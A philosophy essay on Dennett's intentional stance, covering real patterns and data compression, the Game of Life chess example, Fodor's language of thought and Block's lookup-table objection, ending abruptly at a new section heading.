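# The intentional stance: is agency a real pattern or a choice of interpretation?

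## Stances, beliefs and desires, and what the dispute is about

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) introduced the term in 1971 and built a theory of mind on it. According to that theory, anything about which the method yields many reliable predictions has beliefs and desires, and there is nothing more to having them. Other philosophers disagree, for different reasons. Some think that beliefs are structures in the head, some think that there are no beliefs at all, and some think that whether something is an agent depends on its history or its place among people.

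Suppose that someone throws a brick at a man's head and an onlooker predicts that he will duck. In principle, a physicist could make the same prediction by tracing the light from the brick to the man's eyes and the chemical signals from his optic nerve to his muscles, then using the laws of physics to calculate where his head will be half a second later. Someone who knows a little physiology could instead reason that people have reflexes that pull the head away from fast-approaching objects, and that this man's reflexes seem to be working. Most onlookers would reason that the man sees the brick and does not want it to hit him, so he will duck. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses this example to contrast the onlooker's prediction, which is easy, with the physicist's, which Dennett thinks will always be intractable.

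The names for these methods come from *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971). The physicist takes the physical stance, predicting a system's behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. So does a cook who knows what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner, an example from *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981). The physical stance works on everything in principle, but the calculations are unmanageable for anything as complicated as a person or a computer. People mostly use it for breakdowns, because nobody can tell from a computer's program that the computer has been unplugged.

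The physiologist takes the design stance and predicts what a system will do by assuming that it works as its design requires. Almost anyone can tell from a glance at an alarm clock when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Hearts, kidneys and stamens can be predicted in the same way, although no engineer designed them. But the assumption can fail. If you pumped the clock full of liquid helium, you would need physics to predict what it would do next.

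The onlooker takes the intentional stance. Dennett's first example was a chess-playing computer. The best chess programs of 1971, he wrote, had already become too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance, and a human opponent did better by asking what the best move would be, given the rules and the aim of checkmate. The design stance assumes that the machine works as designed, and the intentional stance also assumes that the design is good. Each step away from the physical stance saves an enormous amount of calculation but adds a new way to be wrong. The same person can take the intentional stance towards the computer while playing against it, the design stance while improving its program and the physical stance while repairing it.

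"Intentional" here is a technical word for the way mental states are about something, as a belief can be about a brick. The term comes from the philosopher Franz Brentano and has little to do with doing things on purpose.

### Folk psychology and the propositional attitudes

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people by their beliefs, desires and intentions. Its other names include commonsense psychology and belief-desire psychology, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) lists "the intentional stance" as another. Many philosophers think that the practice rests on a theory, a body of general principles about how beliefs and desires lead to action, which people apply without noticing. Some use "folk psychology" for the theory itself, so an attack on folk psychology may be aimed at the theory, the practice or both.

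Philosophers call the states that folk psychology deals with propositional attitudes. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. An attitude is a stance that someone takes towards a proposition, such as belief, hope, doubt or fear. If one person hopes that there is intelligent life near Alpha Centauri and another fears that there is, they have different attitudes to the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that philosophers use "believe" to mean just taking something to be the case. Believing in this sense requires no reflection and doesn't imply doubt. At any moment, an adult isn't thinking about most of what she believes, such as that she has a head or that the mug is on the desk.

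Attitudes are roughly of two kinds, belief-like and desire-like. A belief is supposed to fit the world and is false if it doesn't, whereas a desire is unsatisfied if the world doesn't fit it. Predicting an action requires both a belief and a desire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Jay, who wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at tonight's party. If you know both things about Jay, you will expect him to stay at home, and anyone who knows that you know them can predict that you will expect this. People make such predictions all day with hardly any effort.

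### Rationality and intentional systems

In *True Believers*, Dennett explains how to predict behavior using the intentional stance. The predictor decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and then expects it to act to further its goals based on those beliefs.

The predictor decides what beliefs an agent ought to have by a rule of thumb, which is to credit it with every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. If a man watched somebody load a gun, for example, the predictor assumes he believes it is loaded. The predictor may ascribe a false belief, but this takes a special explanation, which usually includes many true beliefs. A man may wrongly think a shop is open because he correctly believes that a friend told him so and that the friend is normally reliable.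 For desires, the predictor starts with survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain, procreation and entertainment, then adds whatever the agent believes is a good means to those.

In 1971 Dennett used "rationality" to mean only optimal design relative to a set of goals and constraints, and he added that any prediction also depends on what information the system has. In his example, a mouse can see a cat waiting at a hole on the left and a piece of cheese at another hole. To predict which way the mouse will run, an observer has to ascribe to it something like the belief that there is a cat on the left, and something like the belief that if there is a cat on the left it had better not go left. The observer also has to assume that the mouse puts the two together. Otherwise the mouse might have both beliefs and still go left, and the ascriptions would have no predictive power.

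The predictor starts from an ideal agent, one who believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never believes a contradiction, and then lowers that standard in light of experience. In practice the agent only has to be rational enough to reach the conclusions that matter for what it is about to do. When a prediction fails, people usually suppose that the agent did not hear, or that it wanted something else, before they question its reasoning. If predictions keep failing, the corrections become so cumbersome that the predictor stops assuming rationality and goes back to the design stance, learning how this particular system responds.

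An interpreter also has to ascribe beliefs and desires together. A man's standing under a tree is evidence that he thinks it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and evidence about what he wants depends on what he believes.

An intentional system is anything whose behaviour is reliably and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance. Both adverbs matter, because a looser definition could include even a lectern. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put and made up the beliefs to fit. People, most animals and chess programs are intentional systems. A thermostat barely qualifies, with perhaps half a dozen beliefs.

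Dennett's claims about such systems changed over time. In "Intentional Systems" (1971) he claimed only that one can explain and predict them by ascribing beliefs to them, not that they really have beliefs, and he did not mind if others preferred the term "belief-analogues". By "True Believers" (1981) he held that any intentional system is a believer in the fullest sense. His book *The Intentional Stance* followed in 1987, and in "Real Patterns" (1991) he tried to explain to critics on both sides what sort of reality beliefs have on this view.

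### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The intentional stance should be judged as a way of predicting by its track record rather than its popularity. Astrology is also popular, and it has a definite procedure for deriving predictions from a person's date and hour of birth, but those predictions come true no more often than luck would allow. Folk psychology has a better record. Dennett offered to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five, and the rest would have misheard, slipped or felt like being difficult. Nobody can use the intentional stance to predict the exact words of a politician's speech, however, although one may be quite sure that he will side with the unions against his party. In 1991 Dennett claimed that all the main parties to the dispute accept that folk psychology makes highly reliable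 predictions possible, citing two philosophers who disagree completely about whether beliefs exist. He probably overstated the agreement a little, because by his own account at least one of the other parties might regard this success as something that people who talk about beliefs and desires grant to each other.

Whether the intentional stance's success is an objective fact is a separate question. *True Believers* describes two views of what it is to ask whether someone has a certain belief. On the first, it is like asking whether he has a certain virus, since there is a definite answer inside him that observers can guess at with more or less accuracy. On the second, it is like asking whether he has style or would make a good spouse, and the sensible reply begins with "it depends what you're interested in". Dennett drew on both views, holding that people are free to adopt the intentional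 stance or not, but that how well it would work if they did does not depend on anyone's choice.

Another question is whether each belief corresponds to something inside the system. If Anna believes that there is milk in the fridge, is some particular state of her brain that belief, in the way that a particular entry in a database is the record of an order? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, whose construction is unknown and who becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and an activist for the Democratic Party. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even though nobody knows what is in his head. Philosophers disagree about whether finding nothing like stored representations there would be a reason to withdraw that claim.

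Dennett held that successful intentional predictions cannot confirm or disconfirm any picture of a system's inner design, because the bet on the mathematicians would be just as safe with any Martians one could talk to, whatever their brains were like. Ten years later he warned against confusing the claim that there is a real pattern in people's behaviour, which he thought proven beyond doubt, with the claim that a matching pattern in their brains produces it. One can accept the first claim while doubting the second. He expected some loose version of the idea that the brain contains sentence-like structures to turn out to be correct, and objected only to people who found it obvious.

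### Where the main views stand

Dennett arranges five philosophers, himself included, by how much reality they allow to beliefs.

- Jerry Fodor's view is a strong realism: beliefs are structures in the brain, written in an inner "language of thought", and folk psychology works because it picks them up, dimly and with some noise.
- Donald Davidson is a realist too, but for him beliefs are what an interpreter finds in a person's speech and conduct as a whole, and rival interpretations are like Fahrenheit and Celsius, different scales for the same temperature.
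- Dennett calls his own view mild realism: beliefs are as real as the patterns that the intentional stance picks out, a pattern being a regularity that allows a shorter description than a verbatim listing, and two conflicting patterns may fit one person equally well.
- Richard Rorty is an irrealist, for whom the pattern exists only in the eyes of the beholders.
- Paul Churchland is an eliminativist: he admires the predictive record of folk psychology, but holds that there are no beliefs or desires and that a mature neuroscience will do without them.

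Davidson and Dennett both hold versions of interpretivism, the view that having a belief consists in being correctly interpretable as having it. They disagree about how far correct interpretations can differ.

This classification is Dennett's own, and he puts himself in the middle. Others sort the same philosophers differently. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, for instance, groups them by their attitude to a science of belief, with Fodor among the optimists and Dennett and Churchland among the sceptics.

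Two further views do not fit on the line, because they locate agency outside present behaviour and present brain structure. According to teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed in different versions, what a state is about depends on what it, or whatever uses it, was selected to do, much as the heart is for pumping blood because pumping blood kept hearts in existence. On this view, two systems with different histories could behave identically today and still differ in what their states are about.

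The other view holds that being an agent is a social standing, which people give one another, as someone who can make commitments and be held to account for them. Part of this idea appears in Dennett, who observes that a person who asserts something can be asked both for evidence that it is true and for signs in his behaviour that he really believes it. But Dennett does not base his account on social standing, and he counts his chess computer as an intentional system whether or not it has any place in the community of moral agents.

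## Dennett's position: beliefs as patterns that compress behaviour

For Dennett, whether a thing has beliefs depends on how well we can predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. This method needs limits, because a predictor who could attribute any beliefs and desires he liked could make them fit whatever the thing did. In "True Believers", Dennett gives rules for which ones to attribute. Ten years later, in "Real Patterns", he uses the mathematics of data compression to test whether a description captures something real.

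### Attributing beliefs and desires

The basic rule is to attribute the beliefs and desires that a system ought to have, and the rule of thumb about crediting it with every relevant truth within its experience elaborates this. Relevance depends on the system's interests. A man in a lecture room could easily find out the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, but he normally has no belief about it because it doesn't interest him. The predictor therefore needs some idea of what a system wants before he can list what it believes. Dennett guesses that the rule of thumb would cover more than nine-tenths of a person's beliefs, if anyone could count beliefs, which he doubts. He thinks this holds even for someone whose theories are all wrong. Democritus may have had a completely false physics, but he knew which house he lived in and what to look for in a pair of sandals.

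Language complicates the attribution of desires. A diner can say that he wants a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, but nobody could attribute such a specific desire to a dog. Dennett suspects that putting the desire into words creates some of its precision. If a customer asks for baked beans and the waiter asks how many, the customer has to give a number that he never had in mind. People meet milder demands of this kind all the time without noticing. Dennett thinks this is partly why some philosophers find it obvious that beliefs and desires are like sentences stored in the head.

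The final step, from beliefs and desires to an act, often leaves several possibilities open. In a typical chess position a player has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable. Someone using the intentional stance can therefore rule out about ninety per cent of the moves, even without being able to predict the exact one. The stance also allows long chains of rough predictions. If the American secretary of state announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB, it would be unprecedented, yet anyone could predict that the president would meet the cabinet and dismiss him, newspapers would print editorials about it, and readers would write letters about the editorials.

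### The lectern and the thermostat

Dennett applies the intentional stance to clams, to apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and even to lightning, because an electrician once told him how to protect a water pump by offering the lightning a more obvious way to the ground. The stance works at least a little in all these cases. He excludes the lectern because attributing beliefs to it doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

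This reason for excluding the lectern suggests that something is a believer whenever a predictor gains by treating it as one. Whether it is a believer would then depend on who is predicting. A layman may find it useful to think of a thermostat as wanting the room warmer, but an engineer who understands the mechanism gains nothing by it, so the thermostat would be a believer for the layman and not for the engineer. Likewise, people would not be believers for a sufficiently good physicist, such as the Martians in Robert Nozick's example, who predict human beings particle by particle. Dennett rejects this conclusion. "The decision to adopt the intentional stance is free," he writes, but whether the stance succeeds is an objective fact.

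It is also unclear what a thermostat's beliefs are about. One might say it believes the room is too cold, but it has no concept of a room or of heat. The same control mechanism, connected to other sensors and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. At most, one can say it "believes" that some A is too F, where its current connections determine what A and F are.

Dennett then imagines improving the device. The engineers give it an eye to pick out shivering people, an ear so that the occupants can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December. They also let it choose its fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition requires more internal structure, gives each belief-like state a larger role and leaves fewer other settings in which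 the same device would work. Eventually nobody can think of another job it could do without reorganisation, and at that point Dennett says it has beliefs about heat and about this room. Only one interpretation is then left in practice, although others are always possible in principle.

A system and its environment constrain each other. Moving the simple thermostat to a water tank would not change its internal state, but moving a person to a noticeably different environment would change theirs. A substitute environment that left a person's internal state unchanged would have to be something like Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet that matches Earth in everything its inhabitants can detect. Dennett holds that there is no point on the scale from thermostat to person at which real belief suddenly begins.

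The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers*, compared calling a thermostat intentional to admitting 1 or 2 to the number system. He thought Dennett still asked for unnecessarily complete sets of beliefs and goals, which was like starting the numbers at 2 to convince sceptics that numbers are useful.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would rather not attribute beliefs to the thermostat. He holds that a chemical explanation of any single movement goes deeper than one based on beliefs and desires, but that there is reason to prefer the latter because beliefs and desires group together episodes that have nothing else in common. He makes this grouping a requirement, which he calls the unity condition.

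Suppose an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so there is no reason to mention what the animal wants. Another animal gets food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. These situations have nothing in common except that the animal can do something to get food, and its movements have nothing in common except that they bring it food. This justifies saying that the animal wants food and thinks its movements will bring it some. To allow for mistakes, Bennett also includes situations that merely resemble, to the animal's senses, ones in which it could get food.

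The unity condition helps determine what an animal believes as well as whether it believes anything. A monkey might give an alarm cry to make its companions climb trees or to inform them of a leopard. If it also gives the cry when the right response to a leopard isn't climbing, that supports the second interpretation. A thermostat fails the condition because "it closes the switch below 65 degrees" is enough to explain all its behaviour. Bennett accepts that unity is a matter of degree, but says a thing can still have too little of it to count as having beliefs. He also thinks Dennett should drop the word "stance" because it makes Dennett's position sound more permissive than it is.

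### The bar-code frames

In "Real Patterns", Dennett asks when a pattern is real and when it is only apparent. He argues that his mild realism about beliefs may well be right, though he does not claim to prove it, because a parallel view can be shown to be right about some simpler cases.

His simplest case is a set of six frames, labelled A to F. Each began as ten rows of ninety dots, with groups of ten black dots alternating with groups of ten white ones to form five black bars. Dennett calls this pattern "bar code". He then had a program add different amounts of random noise. Frame D is almost perfect, frames A and C have 25 per cent noise, and frame F looks like a random scatter.

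Suppose you want to send someone an exact copy of a frame. You can always send the bit map, which lists the colour of every dot and takes 900 bits. Or you can say "bar code, except for the following dots" and list the exceptions. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. He takes this from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a random series as one that nobody can describe in appreciably less space than it takes to write it out.

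The saving depends on how you list the exceptions. The position of one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so listing the nine wrong dots in a frame with 1 per cent noise takes 90 bits. With 10 per cent noise, however, there are ninety wrong dots and the list is already as long as the bit map. A better method is to number all the possible sets of wrong dots and send only the number of the right set. If noise has flipped a proportion p of the dots, this takes about 900 × H(p) bits, where

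H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

is the binary entropy of p.

| Noise | Dots flipped | Bits to list each position | Bits with the better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 823 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

Describing the bars takes a few more bits, say 40. The total at 25 per cent noise is then 770 bits, and the pattern is clearly real by Dennett's test. At 33 per cent the total is 863, only slightly shorter than the bit map. The saving disappears at about 38 per cent, and at 50 per cent the description is 40 bits longer than the bit map. This agrees with Dennett's remark that describing frame F as bar code would be slightly worse than sending every dot.

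The result also depends on how much data there is. At 45 per cent noise, knowing about the bars saves only about 6 bits in one frame, fewer than it takes to describe them. Over a hundred such frames it would save about 650 bits, and you would have to describe the bars only once. Dennett treats each frame as a window on a much larger body of data, so he could say that the pattern was there all along and one frame was too small to show it.

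People can fail to notice a pattern that exists. The bars stand out because human eyes are good at finding edges. If you rewrote the dots of a moderately noisy frame as hexadecimal digits, each standing for four dots, almost nobody would see any order in them, although the information would be the same. Training also affects what people notice. Expert chess players can remember a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random. Creatures with other senses or interests might see patterns that people miss.

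### A chess player made of dots

Rows of dots have no behaviour to predict, so Dennett turns to the Game of Life, a simulated world devised by the mathematician John Horton Conway. The world is a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off at any moment and has eight neighbours. If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is at the next tick; if exactly three are on, it will be on; otherwise, it will be off. Because these rules are the entire physics of the Life world and nothing in it is hidden, anyone who applies them can predict its future perfectly.

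Some arrangements of cells keep their shape or repeat it. A group of five cells called a glider changes shape for four ticks, then regains its original shape one cell further along the diagonal. It is natural to speak of one glider travelling across the grid, although the cells themselves only go on and off. An arrangement called an eater destroys gliders that run into it and then returns to its former shape. Someone who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters can predict a great deal without calculating the state of any cell, but the predictions can fail if stray debris breaks one of the objects.

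In principle, one can build a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program, out of gliders and eaters. The science writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take about 10¹³ cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across, and the machine would look like a hazy glow from far enough away to see all of it.

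Dennett supposes that a machine like this is playing chess against itself. An observer could predict its behaviour by computing every cell. One who recognised the computer could follow its program instead, and one who recognised the chess could work out White's best move and expect the stream of gliders that stands for it. The chess prediction might be wrong, since the program may play badly, but the observer can make it in his head, whereas computing every cell means following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks.

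The stance also shortens a record of the game. If it rules out nine-tenths of the legal moves and the actual move is always in the remaining tenth, each move takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, fewer bits to record. Dennett holds that the stance saves just as much work with people, but he doesn't calculate the saving, and it isn't obvious what the bit map of a person's behaviour would be. He relies on the fact that folk psychology works and that nobody could replace it with a physical calculation.

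### Two bettors

Two people can find different real patterns in the same dots. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown bet on the colour of the next dot. Jones bets on a plain bar-code pattern, knowing it will often be wrong, and chooses his odds accordingly. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise. Brown's pattern is much more complicated but is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, so he claims it is more real than Jones's. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because his quicker method lets him place more bets.

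Suppose Jones is wrong 33 per cent of the time. His exceptions then take 823 bits per frame and Brown's take 258, so Brown has the shorter description if his pattern takes less than about 565 bits more to state than Jones's. By Dennett's test, any description that improves on the bit map describes a real pattern, even if it isn't the shortest, so both men have one. Which is more useful depends on how much mistakes matter and how much time there is to calculate. Dennett points out that scientists make the same compromise when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's. He thinks two interpretations of one person can be related in the same way.

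Jones's winnings show that he has an advantage over someone who guesses, but not that his pattern matches the process that produces the dots. Dennett's mild realism requires only the advantage. An astrologer who bet on horoscopes would not have this advantage.

### Whether the test is too easy to pass

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. This length depends on the programming language. Frame F would be highly compressible in a language with a one-letter command for printing it. Dennett discusses a similar trick, naming the frames A to F and sending a single letter. He replies that a system of names has to cover all 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so the names would need as many bits as the bit map.

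Mathematicians reply more generally that for any two general-purpose programming languages there is a constant c such that the complexities they assign to any string differ by at most c, because one can always add a program that translates from one language to the other. The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it could matter for 900 dots, since a translator may itself take more than 900 bits. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, accept the further reply that a small enough universal machine makes any bias from the choice of language negligible.

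K(x) is also uncomputable, so you usually cannot prove that data contain no pattern, although you can prove that they contain one by producing a shorter description. Dennett's noise came from a pseudo-random generator, which is a short program. Anyone who knew the program and its starting value might be able to describe even frame F in fewer than 900 bits.

A more serious worry is that real patterns are too easy to produce. Suñé and Martínez note that writing any random string down twice produces a "dataset" in which that string is a real pattern. They conclude that the test is interesting only for data that come from the world, but leave open what exactly counts as such data.

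McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, goes further and argues that if any pattern is real, all of them are. He treats a pattern as anything that one can subtract from the data to leave a remainder. Oceanographers, for example, subtract patterns from measurements of the height of the sea. The surface is about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the earth rotates, about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because gravity varies, and about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end because of local factors. Someone studying one of these patterns treats the others as noise. McAllister argues that something in the world causes every part of the data, so every pattern that one could subtract is evidence of some cause.

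He also argues that compression cannot separate patterns with a cause from patterns without one. Suppose a pattern with a cause gives the shortest description of some data. An experimenter could change the other causes at work so that a pattern without a cause gives a shorter description of the new data, even though the original cause is still operating.

This is a good objection to the view that each real pattern must correspond to one cause. It is weaker against Dennett, who denies that the order in people's behaviour must come from a matching process in their brains. McAllister's conclusion also seems too strong. One can subtract any string from any data of the same length, including data from a world with completely different causes, so being able to do so is not evidence of anything. A remainder that is simpler than the original data could be evidence, and compression measures this difference.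 Someone who bet on an arbitrary pattern would do no better than chance.

### Prediction and redundancy

Compression concerns existing data, whereas people use the intentional stance to predict what will happen next. A description could compress past behaviour well but predict future behaviour badly. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the pseudonymous jbkjr (2021) recommended Dennett's account to people worried about dangerous AI. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied in the comments that even if treating an AI system as an agent predicts its behaviour well in every situation observed so far, this does not explain why the predictions should remain good in a situation unlike any of those. jbkjr answered that one could require the interpretation to hold in new situations too, but conceded that expecting it to do so would take further assumptions about the system's inner workings. Shah agreed.

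In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross made prediction part of the definition of a real pattern. A pattern must be projectible, which means roughly that one can use it to calculate cases not yet observed. It must also carry information about some data more economically than the bit map does, and it must not be redundant. They measure economy by "logical depth", the number of steps a computer needs to produce a string from its shortest program. Suñé and Martínez restate the definition using Kolmogorov complexity instead.

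Suñé and Martínez then show that the ban on redundancy fails. They imagine three random strings of 200 megabytes each and a dataset that contains all three, in order, twice. The dataset is 1,200 megabytes long, but its shortest description is only about 600. The first random string, A1, is a real pattern in the dataset, since anyone who has it needs only about 400 more megabytes to reconstruct everything. They define Q as A1 followed by 200 megabytes of irrelevant noise, so Q helps only as much as A1 does. But on Ladyman and Ross's definition, a pattern is redundant only if a shorter one can reproduce the entire dataset. Nothing under about 600 megabytes can do that, so Q, at 400 megabytes, counts as real.

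In their repair, a pattern Q is dispensable for a dataset D if there is a simpler pattern P such that K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P). K(D|P) is the length of the shortest program that produces D when given P as an input, so the equation means that adding Q to P does not shorten that program. A1 makes Q dispensable, as it should. A pattern is real if it is indispensable for at least one dataset.

This gives a better reason than Dennett's for excluding the lectern. By the test in "Real Patterns" alone, the lectern's beliefs would seem to be a real pattern, because "it wants to stay where it is" is much shorter than a list of its positions at every moment. But "it stays put" is shorter still and yields the same predictions, so the beliefs are dispensable, whatever the observer already knew. The beliefs of a simple thermostat are dispensable for the same reason, which is close to Bennett's conclusion. Nobody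 knows of a simpler description that yields the same predictions for a person. A complete description of the person's brain would not make the beliefs dispensable, because it would be more complicated than they are.

*Really Real Patterns* (Millhouse, 2022) addresses another way in which patterns can be too easy to find. One could read a game of chess into the vibrations of a rock by using a table that pairs each state of the rock with the right board position, but the table would supply all the chess. Millhouse therefore counts a pattern as well instantiated in a physical system only if a short program can interpret the system as having that pattern. The table for the rock would have to be about as long as a record of the game. The chess player in the Life world should pass, because a fixed scheme for translating gliders into moves works for game after game. The Santa Fe Institute illustrates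 Millhouse's concern with a well-known brain scan of a dead salmon, in which researchers found a signal that correlated with taking another person's perspective. They had scanned the fish to warn neuroscientists against reading too much into their data.

None of these proposals explains why people see the patterns that they do. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, suggests that brains learn by extracting real patterns from what the senses deliver. Because no brain could compute Kolmogorov complexity, he replaces it with the total description length of a model M for data D:

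TDL(M) = L(M) + L(D|M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model, and L(D|M) is the number needed to correct its mistakes. His example is the string 0110111001101110. For simplicity, he counts one bit per mistake and none for the instruction to repeat. Repeating "01" eight times takes 2 bits to state and gets ten digits wrong, for a total of 12. Repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 bits and gets two digits wrong, for a total of 10. Copying out the string takes 16. Of these three models, he prefers the second. Repeating "01101110" twice would total 8 bits, with no mistakes, so the method finds the best model only if it is among the candidates.

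The same sum appears in theories of perception. In predictive coding, a system passes on only the difference between a signal and its prediction of that signal, so a good prediction saves bits. In Bayesian inference, the probability of a model given the data is proportional to P(M) × P(D|M). The best code for an event of probability P takes about −log₂ P bits, so the most probable model also gives the shortest total description of the model and the data. If brains work this way, a child who learns to explain people by what they want and believe has found a short model that leaves few surprises. Gładziejewski assumes that these theories describe real mechanisms in the brain, but some researchers treat the same mathematics only as a useful way of modelling the brain.

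## Realism about inner states: beliefs as structures in the head

Dennett judges whether something has beliefs only by what it does. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and *Psychosemantics* (1987) that beliefs are particular states of the brain that cause behaviour. He thought folk psychology succeeds because it describes those states more or less correctly.

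On this view the brain contains sentences in an inner code, often called Mentalese. Someone who believes that the window is open has a sentence in his brain with that meaning, and his brain uses it as information. If he wants the window to be open, he has the same sentence, but his brain works to make it true. Klempner (1997), in *A Defense of Intentional Realism*, compares this to a sentence in a book, which is a particular bit of ink on a particular page. With a good enough brain scanner and enough psychology, one could point and say, "That's his belief that snow is white." Klempner defends the reality of beliefs but thinks Fodor's account of them is false.

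Fodor's theory also explains how a physical process can follow the meaning of a thought. Suppose a woman's brain contains the sentences "the keys are in the coat or the keys are in the bag" and "the keys are not in the coat". A mechanism that reacts only to the shapes of sentences could detect that they have the forms "A or B" and "not A", and then produce B, "the keys are in the bag". It doesn't need to understand what keys are, but it will never go from true sentences to a false one. If she also wants her keys, the new sentence can make her reach into the bag. Each step in her brain then corresponds to a step in the ordinary explanation of what she did.

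Treating beliefs and desires as separate inner states makes sense of the "because" in explanations of action. Suppose someone goes to a lecture knowing that a friend is speaking and that there will be free food, and would have gone for either reason alone. It still seems that she might have gone because of the friend and not the food. Asking what she would have done without one of the reasons doesn't settle this, since she would have gone anyway. But if the beliefs and desires are separate states, those about the friend may have moved her while those about the food did nothing. Donald Davidson argued that only a causal "because" can pick out the reason on which someone acted, and Fodor wrote that "it's the end of the world" if wanting doesn't literally cause reaching.

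As Dennett describes Fodor's view, folk psychology makes mistakes because slips of performance and observation partly hide the orderly brain process that produces behaviour, much as noise hid the bars in Dennett's bar-code frames.

### Productivity and systematicity

People can think of far more things than they could have learned one at a time. This is called the productivity of thought, and Fodor explains it by saying that thoughts, like sentences, have reusable parts. Ten names and five verbs, for example, can form 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 thoughts of the form "John loves Mary". If one thought can also be put inside another, as in "Mary believes that John loves her", there is no limit. But people are finite, and a sceptic could say that each person can think a very large but limited number of thoughts. Fodor therefore preferred an argument that does not assume an infinite capacity.

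That argument starts from the fact that people who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John". Someone who had learned English from a phrase book, one sentence at a time, might understand only one of them. Real speakers don't have such gaps, because they know what the words mean and how to combine them. The same seems to be true of thought, since anyone who can believe that John loves Mary can believe that Mary loves John. Fodor calls this systematicity. He infers that thoughts also have parts that can change places, and hence that there is a language of thought. He thought the claim that thought is systematic needed defending, but that the inference from it to inner structure did not, "for want of an alternative account".

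Maps can be systematic without being sentences. A style of map that can show a church north of a pub can also show a pub north of a church. Systematicity is therefore evidence that thoughts have parts, but not that the parts combine as words do.

Klempner thinks that systematicity is also consistent with Dennett's approach. One could develop this view by arguing that we are justified in saying someone believes that John loves Mary only if they can distinguish John from Mary and loving from being loved, and expect different behaviour from each person. Someone who could do all that would also be able to believe that Mary loves John. This explains why we would attribute both capacities or neither, but not how a brain comes to have them, which is what Fodor wanted to know.

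Dennett took that question seriously. When engineers try to give a machine ten per cent more inputs or words to recognise, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude. The brain avoids this, so it must represent things in a compact and extendible way, and human language is the only model we have of such a system. Dennett considered this a good reason to pursue Fodor's hypothesis. He added that every detailed version so far had run into the same rapid growth in complexity, which ought to temper enthusiasm for what Fodor called "the only game in town".

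### Block's lookup table

Even if Fodor is wrong about Mentalese, behaviour might not be enough for belief. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described a machine that could respond sensibly to anything one might say to it without being intelligent, contrary to the view that this ability is enough for intelligence. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being clever.

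Two people could type only finitely many conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers listing every one in which the second speaker's contributions are sensible. They might choose the replies that his Aunt Bertha would give. When a user types a sentence, a machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next line. When the user answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine could discuss anything for an hour using replies that the programmers thought of, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

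He extends the idea from typing to everything a person can do. An intelligent creature could have eyes that deliver pictures made of a finite number of black and white dots. It could then receive only finitely many sequences of pictures in a lifetime. Programmers could in principle list a suitable movement for each sequence and put the list into a robot.

Block claims only that some ways of producing behaviour rule out intelligence, not that a thinker must work as humans do. He would call Martians with very different minds intelligent if they wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films. His other example is a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so his brilliant moves are not evidence that he is brilliant.

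This is an objection to Dennett's premise that a system has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and voluminously. The stance would work as well on the machine as on Aunt Bertha. The machine's replies would also contain the same real pattern as hers, because Dennett's compression test applies to the behaviour, not to what produced it. So if the machine has no beliefs, the premise is false.

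### How large the table would be

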